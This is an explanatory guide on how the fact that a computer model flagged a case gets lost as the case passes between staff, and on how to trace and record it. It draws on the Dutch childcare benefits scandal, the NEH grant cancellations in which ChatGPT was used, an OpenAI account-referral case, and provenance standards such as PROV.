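# Recording and Labelling the Algorithmic Origin of a Decision as It Passes Between People

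## How the origin of a flag is lost between colleagues

Many organisations use a computer model to decide which people, cases or items their staff should look at first. A benefits office may score claims by how likely they are to contain an error, and a hospital may run software that alerts nurses to patients who are getting worse. Several people usually then work on a flagged case. A clerk may open a file, a specialist may investigate, and someone else may make the decision. Months later, another person may have to judge whether that decision was right, and by then the file may not show that a model flagged the case.

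A *flag* is a mark that singles out a person, case or item for attention, whether a model or a human made it. A *hand-off* is the point where one person, team or system passes a case to the next. The *provenance* of a flag is the record of where it came from and what each person and system did with it. Most people who handle a case need only a small part of that record, the *origin label*, which is a few words on the screen such as "selected by a model" or "selected by lot".

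For example, a hypothetical benefits office handles 100,000 claims a year and has enough staff to check 6,000. A model scores every claim between 0 and 1, and the office checks the 4,000 with the highest scores. It checks another 1,000 because of tip-offs from the public, and picks the last 1,000 at random to compare with the model's choices. A checked case is handed off up to four times, from the selection system to an intake clerk, then to an investigator, then to a decision officer and, if the claimant objects, to an appeal reviewer.

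The model in this office finds cases but doesn't decide them, which is *automated detection*. If it also stopped the payment, that would be *automated decision*. A file needs to show the two separately because a human decision often follows an automated detection.

### Four hand-offs, four ways to lose the origin

Suppose the model scores a claim for rent support at 0.87. The selection system puts the claim on a daily list, with the score and the word "model" beside the claim number. The intake clerk then has to open the file in a different program and retype the name, claim number and type of benefit. That program has no field for the flag's origin, so the origin is lost at the first hand-off.

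Suppose the two programs do share a source box, but staff rarely fill it in because the office keeps separate lists for model selections, tip-offs and random checks. Investigators can tell where a case came from by the list it is on. A manager then sensibly merges the lists into one queue, sorted by date, to even out the workload. Every case with an empty source box loses the record of its origin.

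At the third hand-off, the investigator writes a summary for the decision officer: "Concerns about declared rent. Lease requested, not received." The summary is accurate, but it omits that the concerns began as a number produced by an algorithm. The decision officer will probably assume they are the investigator's own.

The appeals system, the last in the chain, has no field for a score, so the decision officer picks "high risk" from a menu of status words. A tip-off that the investigator took seriously gets the same label. To the appeal reviewer who opens the file, a clerk, an investigator and a decision officer all seem to have had doubts about the claimant, although all three only passed on the same score.

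Retyping and merging leave the flag's origin blank, which a careful reader can notice. With a free-text summary or a status word, the loss is harder to notice because the text looks like a human judgement.

Small losses at each hand-off add up quickly. Suppose each hand-off keeps the origin in 90% of cases, independently of the others, and nobody restores a lost origin. If all 4,000 model-selected cases went through all four hand-offs to appeal, about 2,620 (0.9^4, or about 66%) would still carry their origin, and about 1,380 would arrive with no sign that a model chose them. At 99% per hand-off, about 160 would lose their origin. To keep the total loss to 1%, every hand-off would have to preserve the origin in about 99.75% of cases.

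The 90% figure and the independence of the steps are assumptions for illustration. Real losses are probably clustered, because if a form has no box for the source, every case that passes through it loses the record of its origin, however careful the staff are at the other three steps.

If tip-offs and random checks lose their origins at the same rate, 2,064 of the 6,000 files end up blank. Only the tip-offs began with a person, so a reviewer who assumes that a person noticed each blank file would be wrong five times out of six.

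### The Dutch childcare benefits model

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) recounts how the Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of childcare benefit fraud, in some cases over a missing signature or a late payment, and demanded large sums back at once. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. A risk model contributed to the harm, but Amnesty International does not attribute all of it to the model. Harsh rules and a rigid reading of them caused much of it.

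*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, established how the model selected applications. Toeslagen, then the benefits department of the tax authority, trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model scored each application from 0 to 1 by comparing it with those examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the nursery. Staff manually checked the applications with the highest scores, which were therefore those that most resembled earlier incorrect ones. Until October 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the data protection authority judged that use discriminatory.

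The model ran every month from April 2013 to November 2019 and also covered rent benefit, according to a letter to parliament from the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior minister responsible. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Toeslagen set the number of checks by how many staff were available, so in months with few staff, only the applications with the highest scores were checked. Whether an application near the cut-off was selected therefore depended partly on staffing.

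Only staff decided whether a selected applicant was entitled to the money, but Amnesty International notes that the tax authority approved low-scoring applications automatically. Amnesty's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) uses the term "semi-automated" for systems that select cases for human review, and calls on states to prohibit risk profiling altogether in law enforcement, migration and social security. Better records of a flag's origin would not meet that demand, which concerns the selection itself.

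The tax authority told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens in writing that the handling employee "does not know why the system selects a case", and the regulator found that staff could not see which indicators had produced a score. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën went a little further, saying that staff knew neither the reason for the check nor the score. Amnesty International reports the same gap in staff knowledge but drew on the regulator's investigation, so its account adds little independent confirmation.

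All of this is good evidence that the reason was missing, but weaker evidence that staff did not know a model had chosen the case. The tax authority's own sentence refers to a "system" that selects, which suggests that some of them knew.

Further along the chain, the origin of the flag did become unclear. The benefits agency's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) compares 1,200 files that the model had selected with 1,200 files from other checks. In one comparison group, the applications were also labelled "high risk", but by a caseworker after an earlier check. A second group was selected using a rule of thumb that large payments carry a larger risk of error. So the same phrase could mean a model's score, a colleague's judgement or the size of a payment. The study also quotes a parliamentary inquiry, which found that the model was originally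 meant to find applications likely to contain errors and that its users confused this with the risk of fraud.

After a check, caseworkers could add the mark *afwijkend behandelen* ("treat differently"), which sent every later change or new application from that person to manual handling. They added it to 233 of 600 model-selected childcare files and 186 of 600 files in the comparison group. In the model-selected files, the next caseworker would see a colleague's instruction and could easily miss that the model had originally selected the file.

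These counts come from a sample that the agency balanced by outcome, so they do not give the rate among all applicants. The practical effect seems to have been modest, since staff asked for new evidence in only 7 of the 233 cases. The study found no sign that staff treated model-selected applicants more harshly than others. However, it covered only the procedure, not whether each decision was right, and its comparison group for rent benefit turned out to be unsuitable.

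The scores also went to people outside the checking team. In December 2021 the government told parliament that fraud investigations inside Toeslagen had not used the model. Four months later, after questions from the media, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) corrected this and said that a screening team had added the scores to its assessments of suspected abuse, and that Toeslagen had used them to pick addresses for joint projects with other public bodies.

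In *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023), the consultancy PwC then tried to find out how far the scores had spread. It studied about 2,000 documents, spoke to more than 50 employees and drew on searches of 46 shared mailboxes. It could not settle the question, because Toeslagen had answered occasional internal requests for scores without recording them, and the search did not cover individual employees' mailboxes. The surviving documents did show that the score had helped to select 107 addresses for the joint projects and was the only reason for selecting 56 of them.

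Even for the ordinary checks, some connections could no longer be traced. About 2% of the checked applications led to an entry in the tax authority's fraud blacklist, but PwC could not tell whether the check that followed the score had caused the entry, because other kinds of handling could also lead to one. In the joint projects, inspectors examined an address only if at least two partners had selected it. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2023) told parliament that nobody can now see which addresses met that condition.

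Since 2022 the agency has used a different algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them a personal adviser. The Dutch Court of Audit found in May 2025 that colleagues who look for abuse could also read the advisers' notes, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), a news agency report of 5 December. A colleague who sees only the notes could think that a parent the algorithm picked out for help was under suspicion. An origin label that gave the purpose of the selection would reduce that risk, though it would not justify the access.

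### Who needs the origin, and for what

The *frontline staff*, the people who first act on a flagged case, need to know where a flag came from to understand what it is evidence of. A tip-off is an allegation that an investigator can check. A model's flag means that the claim resembles earlier claims that turned out to be wrong. A random check is not evidence of anything about the claimant, and an investigator who mistakes it for a sign of suspicion will start out suspecting the claimant without reason.

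A *reviewer* is anyone who later checks the decision, such as a supervisor, an appeal officer, an auditor or a judge. In the invented office, the appeal reviewer has to work out how many independent reasons for doubt the file contains, and can mistake one score for three opinions if the file doesn't record the flag's origin.

The *affected person*, whom the flag is about, needs to know what to contest. Amnesty International found that Dutch parents who asked what was wrong with their applications often got no answer. A parent who knows that a model made the selection can at least ask what data it used and whether they were correct.

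The organisation needs to know where a flag came from to find its own mistakes. When a model turns out to be faulty, someone has to list the people it selected. In the Dutch case, there were about 79,000 between 2014 and 2019, according to the count the Staatssecretaris van Financiën gave parliament. The organisation also needs this information when it retrains the model. The Staatssecretaris explained that Toeslagen used the results of the model's own selections as new training examples, together with some applications it had drawn at random. Unless an organisation can distinguish these groups, it cannot know how far its model is learning from its own earlier choices.

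These needs differ from the need to understand the model. The origin of a flag is a fact about the case's history, namely that a model selected this claim on this date for this kind of check. An explanation covers how the model produced the score, for instance that a long distance to the nursery and a small personal contribution raised it. A caseworker may know that a model selected the file without knowing why. A later reader may also see a note about the distance and the small contribution and assume the investigator noticed them, without knowing that a model was involved.

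### Decision provenance and reviewability

The idea of keeping such a history comes from two pieces of research at Cambridge that share some authors. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) starts from data provenance, the scientific practice of recording where data came from, where they went and what happened to them on the way, so that results can be reproduced. The paper proposes doing the same for decisions. *Decision provenance* means recording the whole chain of inputs to a decision, the decision itself and its later effects, along with the people and organisations involved. The paper compares this to tracking goods through a supply chain.

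Singh and colleagues observe that people usually lose sight of data once it crosses a technical boundary, such as between two programs, or an administrative one, such as between two organisations. Their examples are mostly machines that send data to other machines, such as sensors and smart-city systems. The same thing happens when the intake clerk retypes a claim number from one screen into another, and this case may be harder because no software connects the two screens to record the transfer. The paper proposes a method but reports no trial of it in an office.

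In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) shifted attention from data to the whole process, including the people involved. They took their approach from English administrative law, where a court reviewing an official decision examines how the official reached it as well as the result. A process is *reviewable* if its owners have broken it into technical and organisational steps and kept suitable records at each one, so that an outsider can examine a single decision or the whole process. They argue that explaining the model cannot make a process reviewable, because the problem often starts elsewhere, for example in the purpose for which an organisation uses the model.

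Cobbe and colleagues also name a cause that fits the invented office well, *unwitting opacity*. It arises when the people who design or run a system do not think to record its organisational side, perhaps because they are unaware that anyone will need that record. A form without a source box is an example. However, Cobbe and colleagues warn that indiscriminate recording creates privacy and surveillance risks, and that too much information, or the wrong kind, can fail to help a reviewer see what happened.

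## Tracing an action back to the model that started it

Before an organisation can record where its flags come from, it has to find out which of its actions start with a model. It has to do this by examining real cases, because the staff in the middle of a case often don't know, and a list of official software leaves out any tool an employee opened in a browser.

### Walking back, then forward

A trace best starts with actions that matter to people outside the organisation, such as stopping a payment, closing an account or cancelling a grant. It should also cover decisions to do nothing, such as not calling the police, because they can matter as much and usually leave fewer records. For each kind of action, the investigator takes perhaps twenty recent cases and works backwards from the last document in each, because a single case would show the usual route but miss the exceptions.

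The trace should record, for each step, who acted, in which system, what they saw and what they could change. People tend to get the last two wrong. They describe what the database holds when asked what a colleague saw. In the invented benefits office, the database holds the model's score, but the decision officer saw only the investigator's summary. People also quote the job description to show what a colleague could change. A better test is to ask for a recent *override*, a human decision that departs from what the model recommended. If nobody can find one, the colleague may not be able to change the outcome in practice.

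A trace needs to continue past the first person it reaches. If it reaches an investigator's note, for example, the next step is to find out what made the investigator open that file. The trace ends only at a model output or at something that plainly came from elsewhere, such as a neighbour's phone call or a draw by lot.

The organisation then traces in the other direction, from models to actions. It lists every model output it produces or buys, and follows each one through exports, emailed spreadsheets and dashboards until it leads to an action or is not passed on any further. This finds uses that tracing back from an action misses. For example, someone who started from the ordinary Dutch benefit checks would not have found the joint projects that used the same scores. Singh and colleagues also count design choices as part of the chain, so the map should show who set the cut-off for a flag,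 and when.

The two walks should meet. An action with no traceable start, or an output with no traceable end, marks a gap.

### Five roles a model can play

| Role | What the model does | In the invented benefits office | What staff still control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Singles out a case | Puts a claim on the daily list | Whether anything is wrong, and what to do about it |
| Rank | Puts cases in order | Sorts the queue by score | Each outcome, but only for the cases they reach |
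| Recommend | Proposes an outcome | Suggests "suspend payment" | Whether to follow the suggestion |
| Draft | Writes text that a person files or sends | Writes the summary for the decision officer | Corrections, if they have time to check |
| Decide | Settles the outcome | Stops the payment | Nothing, until somebody objects |

One model can play several of these roles, and its role can change even when the software doesn't. If a manager tells investigators to justify every flagged claim they close, a score that was only used to detect cases now also serves as a recommendation about the outcome. The map therefore needs to show the role each model plays in practice at each step, rather than one role per model.

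### Where models are easy to miss

Ranking often leaves no flag. Suppose investigators receive a queue of 500 claims a month, get through 400, and the rest drop off the list. If a model sorts the queue, its ranking determines which 100 claims nobody checks. This is *algorithmic allocation*, the use of a model to determine which cases go to which staff, and in what order. The investigators will say, truthfully, that they take the cases as they come, so the person drawing the map has to ask which column sorts the list and what fills that column.

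Cases that nobody sees are even harder to trace. In the invented office, 94,000 claims a year go through unopened, mostly because their scores were low. Each of those outcomes also followed from a model output, but there is no investigation file to trace it through. This matters to a claimant whom the office has underpaid, because a check might have found the mistake. "Paid without a check" therefore belongs on the list of actions.

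When an employee pastes a case into a chatbot and copies the answer into the file, the case system records only the employee's name. Asking staff which tools they used on their last ten cases will reveal some of this copying, provided they don't expect to be punished for answering.

### Did it start with a model, and would it have happened anyway?

Whether an action began with a model output (its *origin*) is a separate question from whether it would have happened without that output (its *dependence*).

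A log can show what started an action. If it records that a model flagged a claim on 3 March and that an investigator first opened the file on 5 March because of that flag, the investigation began with the model. If a tip-off about the same claim arrived on 4 March, the map should show both the flag and the tip-off.

A log cannot show whether the action taken on a claim depended on the flag. The action depended on the flag if the claim would have been handled differently had staff not received it, but an organisation can observe only one of these outcomes for each claim. It can instead compare a group of claims for which staff received the flag with a group for which they didn't.

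Suppose the invented office takes its 4,200 highest-scoring claims and withholds the flag from 200 of them, chosen at random. Payment is stopped on 800 (20%) of the 4,000 flagged claims and, through tip-offs and routine renewals, on 10 (5%) of the 200 unflagged ones. At that 5% rate, about 200 of the 800 stopped payments would have been stopped anyway and about 600 depended on the flag, though nobody can say which 600. The estimate of 200 is rough because it rests on only ten cases, and anything from about 100 to 360 is plausible. The office's ordinary random checks cannot replace this comparison, because they measure how often claims in general contain errors, not how often payment on high-scoring claims would be stopped without a flag.

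Withholding flags is unacceptable where someone could die if a case is missed. A weaker alternative is to compare cases just above the cut-off with cases just below it, which should be similar apart from the flag.

Whether a model started a case and whether the outcome depended on the model are separate questions, and organisations sometimes answer one to avoid the other. They may say that their staff would have found the case anyway, but even if that is true, the case still began with a model. It is also a mistake to treat a log that lists the model first as proof that the outcome depended on it.

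### The humanities grants

In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had already awarded to scholars, museums and other recipients. Some recipients sued. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, the federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) used emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct how the cancellations came about, so they can be traced back from the cancellation letters.

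The letters carried the name of Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman. In the version McMahon reproduces, the stated reasons are that the grant "no longer effectuates the agency's needs and priorities" and that the NEH is redirecting its funds to further the president's agenda. It includes no explanation of how the grant was selected. McDonald did not write or send it. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit created in 2025, did both, using an email address outside the NEH's official channels.

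Recipients who wrote to the NEH could learn who had cancelled their awards, but apparently not how. The agency's chief information officer told one of them that DOGE had done it and that NEH staff "didn't realize it was happening".

The letters trace back to a spreadsheet. Justin Fox, who ran the review for DOGE with Nate Cavanaugh, sent McDonald lists that marked grants "Yes" or "No" for a connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), with a short "DEI Rationale" beside each. McDonald testified that he did not know anyone had used ChatGPT to produce these entries. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare the grants whose rationale showed no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused, so in practice McDonald could not change any entry on the list, although as acting chairman he should have been able to.

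The spreadsheet drew on more than one source. NEH staff had earlier rated grants from the Biden years as high, medium, low or "N/A" for their connection with DEI and related subjects. Fox had run his own keyword search, with terms such as "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot". He then put the short descriptions of the grants that staff had marked "N/A" into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in less than 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." and followed by a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI, and neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

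The answer was "Yes" for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, a plan to digitise old radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, and a discussion series on Chinese American veterans. It was "No" for a reading programme for veterans and others in West Texas.

Fox copied the explanations word for word into his lists and combined them with the staff ratings. The origin of the text was lost at this step, since Fox knew that a chatbot had written it but McDonald, the next person to read it, did not.

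ChatGPT's roles here were to detect and to draft. Fox called its answers an "intermediary step", but the government could not identify any grant he had kept after disagreeing with a "Yes", so a "Yes" had much the same effect as a decision. Recording that a flag came from a model still does not shift the blame to the model. When the government suggested that ChatGPT had caused any bias in the classification, McMahon replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument" and held the officials responsible.

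The lawsuit also shows how badly a map can go wrong if it relies on the official file. The government first produced 27 documents as the record of its decision, all from the NEH, and none mentioned keyword searches or AI. It handed over about 3,700 more, which revealed both, only after McMahon ordered it to add to the record. A reader of the first set could easily have concluded that the NEH's own staff had chosen the grants. Cobbe and colleagues had warned more generally that an incomplete record can make a problem appear to lie where it doesn't.

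It is much less clear how far the cancellations depended on ChatGPT. McMahon counts 1,057 grants that the government marked as DEI and cancelled for that reason alone, but the lists combined staff ratings with ChatGPT's answers, so ChatGPT may have marked a different number. The lists of grants to cancel had about 1,477 entries, so about 420 had no DEI mark. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. If Cavanaugh was right that no DEI grant could be kept, those 40 were unmarked too, and roughly nine in ten of the 460 or so unmarked grants were cancelled.

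Judging by that crude comparison, most of the marked grants would probably have been cancelled anyway. The comparison is a poor substitute for random assignment, because the unmarked grants differed from the marked ones and the reviewers broadened their criteria over time. One NEH official testified that the reviewers came to target anything that "didn't fit the priorities of the new administration".

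The legal result did not depend on this. McMahon examined the grounds the officials had acted on and held that both, the DEI label and the link to the Biden administration, violated the First Amendment. She blocked the cancellations on 7 May 2026, and the NEH has begun to restore the grants, according to the Free Speech Center. Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* notes that the case is now before a federal appeals court.

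### The account OpenAI did not refer to the police

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to police, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. In its first public statement, quoted in CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026), the company said it had found the account through efforts that included "automated tools and human investigations", but did not specify which came first.

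Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's minister for AI on 26 February that an automated system detected the account and the case then went to human review. The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". One automated detection therefore led to two human decisions, one to ban the account and one not to refer it. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* reports that the police confirmed OpenAI contacted them only after the attack.

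The decision against a referral is the least documented part of the trace. O'Leary does not say how many people reviewed the account, what they saw or who made the final decision. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's page that relies on the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the account, that some of them favoured telling the police, and that the company's leaders decided against it. A lawsuit in California alleges that OpenAI rejected two recommendations to refer the account, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia has also sued over the failure to warn.

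If the accounts of internal disagreement are right, there was one more hand-off, from the reviewers to their managers, and the outcome changed there. O'Leary's letter neither confirms nor rules this out. An accurate map would mark that step as uncertain until better evidence appears.

By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria. A case could now qualify even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts helped assess difficult cases. O'Leary also promised a direct contact point for the Canadian police and regular reviews of the thresholds in the automated detection systems.

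She added that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the same account if it discovered it today. This is also a claim about what would have happened under different conditions, here with new criteria but the same flag from the model. It suggests that the lack of a referral depended on the old criteria, but the company was under heavy pressure and knew the outcome when it made the claim. An outsider could test the claim only by giving the original material to reviewers who don't know the outcome. The letter contains no evidence on whether anyone would have found the account without the automated system.

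The attacker also had a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting returning banned users missed. The company found it only after the attacker's name became public, and then passed it to the police. Tracing back from the ban would not have revealed the second account, because it had produced no flag, review or file. To find such cases, an organisation has to start with people it learned about in some other way and check how its detection system handled them.

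### Signs of an incomplete map

A map can look finished and still have a model missing. These signs are worth checking for:

- The earliest entry in a case is somebody's opinion, such as "concerns about declared rent", with no event, tip-off or document behind it.
- A list has no known author or selection rule. "We got it from head office" is not an origin.
- Notes that several people supposedly wrote have the same length and shape. Hundreds of explanations that all start with "Yes." and stay under 120 characters probably came from one prompt.
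- The numbers don't add up. If a model flagged 4,000 claims and the map accounts for 3,700, the other 300 went somewhere.
- Two people each believe that the other one made the decision, or the person who signed cannot explain why one case went ahead and a similar one did not. McDonald could not explain why some grants had survived.
- All the documents come from one organisation although staff from another took part.
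- Part of the work went through a channel that keeps no record. Fox and Cavanaugh used Signal, a messaging app, with automatic deletion. They testified that they had no substantive discussions about the grants there, but the deleted messages are no longer available to check.
- Every model on the map also appears in the official software inventory. In an office where staff can open a chatbot in a browser, that more likely means that nobody asked them.

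## What the record of a flag should contain

A map shows which models usually lead to which actions, but a reviewer examining one case needs a record of what happened in that case. Staff and systems have to write the record while the case is in progress, because a year later nobody can reliably work out what a colleague saw on a screen.

Because the case changes hands, the record needs more than one entry. In a workable design, the selection system writes the first entry when it raises the flag, and another entry is added at each hand-off. The examples below come from the rent support claim that the model in the fictional benefits office scored at 0.87.

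### A minimum record

| Field | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case identifier | R-4417, the same in every system | Nobody can join the entries once a clerk reopens the case in another program |
| Model and version | Rent model 3.2 | If version 3.2 proves faulty, the office cannot list the people it selected |
| Output and threshold | Score 0.87, cut-off 0.81 | A marginal selection looks the same as a clear one |
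| Time | Flag raised 3 March, 06:10; entry written 06:10 | Nobody can tell whether the flag or a tip-off came first |
| Recipient | Investigator 12 | A reviewer has nobody to ask |
| What the recipient saw | Claim number, type of benefit, "selected by a model"; no score | A reviewer assumes that the investigator knew everything in the database |
| What the recipient checked | Declared rent against the lease; lease not received | Three people who passed on one score look like three people who checked |
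| What the recipient changed | Added a note about the lease; left the flag in place | Nobody can count overrides |
| Resulting status and its expiry | Awaiting lease until 19 March | A temporary doubt stays on the file for good |

Every entry should include the identifier and the time, but only the first should include the model, output and threshold. If the flag came from a person or a random draw, the first entry should give that source instead of the model's name, for example "phone call from the public" or "random check".

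The record should include both the score and the cut-off that applied that day. A score means little without the cut-off, which can change with staffing, as it did at the Dutch benefits agency. The record should also include the model version, because retraining can change a claim's score from 0.87 to 0.64 although nothing about the claim has changed.

The system should store a copy of the values the recipient saw on the screen. Software can also fill in most of the other fields, so staff only have to enter what they checked and why they changed anything. This limits the time they spend on the form.

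The field for checks has to allow the answer "nothing", because that is the true answer for an intake clerk who only passes the claim on. If the form requires a check, the clerk will probably pick one from the menu without having done it.

An expiry can be a date or an event, such as the arrival of the lease. Marks that affect later cases, such as the Dutch "treat differently", most need an expiry.

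### Detection, decision and "unknown"

Automated detection and automated decision need separate fields because either can occur without the other. In the invented office, the model flags a claim and an officer decides it (detection only). If the office pays a low-scoring claim without anyone opening it, software has decided the claim but no model has flagged it (decision only). A system that flagged a claim and stopped the payment would do both. A single box marked "AI used" or "Generative AI" would get the same tick in all three cases.

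The decision field also needs a middle value, "partly automated", because decisions often involve both a person and a model. This value could cover both an officer who reads the file for an hour and one who confirms a recommended suspension in four seconds. The office can define it by whether a person looked at the case before the action took effect, and record in the checks field what that person did.

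Each field should accept "unknown" as an answer distinct from "no". Suppose the origin is lost for 10% of the 6,000 checked files, at the same rate for every source. Then 3,600 files are recorded as selected by a model, 1,800 as selected through a tip-off or a random check, and 600 have no recorded origin. If the form has only a tick box for "selected by a model", the 600 count as "no", and the office will report that the model selected 60% of the files when the true share is 67%. With a separate "unknown", the office can report that the share is between 60% and 70%, and it knows which 600 files to look into.

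A blank is different again. It means that nobody has answered yet, whereas "unknown" means that somebody looked and could not find out.

*Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) describes a prototype that records AI agents' work along these lines. It stores each accepted fact about a case with its source and version, and has explicit entries for unknown facts and for conflicts. Salas also tried a rule that stopped a case when required material was missing. In a first test on synthetic cases from outside the setting in which Salas had designed the rule, it stopped every incomplete case but also every complete one. An office that holds up files until every origin field has a definite value runs a similar risk, and its staff may learn to enter anything that lets the file through.

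### The rent-support case as a graph

PROV is a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for describing provenance. It has three basic types. An *entity* is a thing, such as a score, a file or a letter. An *activity* is something that happens over time, such as a scoring run or an investigation. An *agent* is a person, organisation or piece of software that is responsible for an activity or an entity.

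Named relations connect them. An activity *used* an entity, and an entity *wasGeneratedBy* an activity. One entity *wasDerivedFrom* another, and an activity *wasAssociatedWith* an agent. The relations point backwards in time, from a result to what came before it. Here is a shortened version of the rent-support case:

```
letter           wasDerivedFrom     decision
decision         wasDerivedFrom     summary
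summary          wasDerivedFrom     case file
case file        wasDerivedFrom     list entry
list entry       wasDerivedFrom     score 0.87
score 0.87       wasGeneratedBy     scoring run
scoring run      used               claim form
scoring run      wasAssociatedWith  rent model 3.2
decision         wasGeneratedBy     decision step
decision step    wasAssociatedWith  decision officer
```

Searching the graph can now answer the question "did this letter begin with a model?" The search starts at the letter and follows every *wasDerivedFrom* link back through earlier entities. At each entity, it looks up the activity that generated the entity and the agent responsible for that activity. After five links it reaches the score, finds that the agent was rent model 3.2, and can stop. The same graph shows that a human made the decision, so the two automation fields are "yes" for detection and "no"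 for decision.

If the intake clerk retypes the claim number and no system records that the case file came from the list entry, the search stops at the case file. The correct answer is then "unknown", because the file must have a source that wasn't recorded. "No" is correct only if every branch of the search ends at a recorded source that isn't a model, such as a phone call or a draw by lot.

A path from the letter back to a model doesn't always mean that the case began with a model. If the decision officer used a chatbot to tidy the wording, the letter would also derive from the chatbot's draft, even if the case began with a phone call. To find the origin, the search has to go through the case file to what made somebody open it. A path also doesn't show that the decision depended on the flag, since payment might have stopped without it.

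PROV has a ready-made type for software agents but none for predictive models. The software agent type would also cover the program that draws the random checks, so the office has to add its own types for "model", "random draw" and "tip-off".

The links can also be followed forward. If version 3.2 turns out to be faulty, a forward search from its scores finds every file, decision and letter that came from them. When the missing lease arrives, a search from the entry "lease not received" finds the decisions to review. Salas tested this kind of selective correction on a small invented workflow. After a policy change, the prototype repeated 3 tasks over three runs, compared with 18 for a full rerun, and both methods brought the work up to date. The reduction depends on complete links, and Salas wrote the test cases.

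### Turning the record into sentences

A graph is unsuitable for most of the people who need the answer. Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues built a service that turns PROV records into plain sentences (*A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, 2022). They tried it on simulations of a bank's credit card decision and a local authority's allocation of school places.

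First, a legal expert set out which explanations the law or the organisation required and wrote an example of each. Engineers then marked the words that would change from case to case, such as the name of a credit agency, and designed templates so that the record would include them. Each template is a small piece of a graph, with gaps for values. The application logs only those values, and the service assembles the full graph when someone asks for an explanation.

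A query then starts at the decision and follows the derivation links back to the facts it needs. Huynh and colleagues wrote their own query language for this, partly because SPARQL, a common language for querying graphs, returns only the two ends of such a path, not the steps between them. The last component puts the results into a fixed sentence plan, such as "Your credit score was impacted by" followed by the relevant records. It can address the same sentence to the applicant or to bank staff. The team avoided generative AI for the wording because explanations that the law requires must not mislead.

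For the benefits office, the same method could produce the sentences "A model selected your claim for a check on 3 March" and "An investigator asked for your lease on 5 March." Every fact in these sentences has to be in the record first. Several times, Huynh and colleagues had to change the templates because a sentence needed information that was missing from the record. An office can avoid some of this rework by drafting the sentences it will owe people before it decides which fields to record.

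The school process took about 3.2 person-days for 12 sentences, or two hours each. The credit card process took 29.6 person-days for 34 sentences, but that included some of the work of building the service. Both figures are estimates based on the dates of the first and last changes to the code. Three of the authors did the engineering. They didn't have to connect the service to a working system, which could easily take more work than the sentences did.

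### When a record is good enough

In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) asks what a record must contain once somebody has turned an open question into an official status, such as "accepted" or "released". Later readers tend to take such words too broadly, and the same is true of the decision officer's "high risk" in the invented office.

According to Brandes, an independent researcher, a reader who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to do four things: explain why the status exists, see the limits of what it can support (*bound* it), work through the decision again (*re-derive* it) and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these uses and tests each one by imagining a record that answers only the other nine. If the reader could no longer do one of the four things, Brandes keeps the question. The table applies the ten questions to the suspended rent support.

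| Question | Needed to | Answer in the rent-support case |
|---|---|---|
| Who asserted what? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | The investigator proposed suspending payment |
| Why was the matter unsettled? | Explain, bound | The lease is missing, but the declared rent may be right |
| What material did the decision rest on? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | The score, the request for the lease, the lack of a reply |
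| Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge | The decision officer |
| Which rule applied, and how? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | The office may suspend payment 14 days after an unanswered request |
| What status resulted, where and for how long? | All four | Rent support suspended until the lease arrives, with a review by 24 June |
| What does the status not establish? | Bound | That the rent is wrong, or that the claimant lied |
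| What must stay true for it to hold? | Bound, challenge | The lease is still missing |
| Can somebody repeat the decision? | Re-derive | The deadline, yes; the score, only with version 3.2 and its inputs |
| Where and on what grounds can somebody challenge it? | Challenge | At the appeals unit, for example with proof of posting |

The minimum record covers some of this, but not the rule, the limits of the status or the route of challenge, which the intake clerk doesn't need to supply. Brandes reserves the full set for decisions on unsettled matters and considers an ordinary log enough for an event or for a model output that nobody adopted. In the invented office, only the decision officer would have to answer all ten questions.

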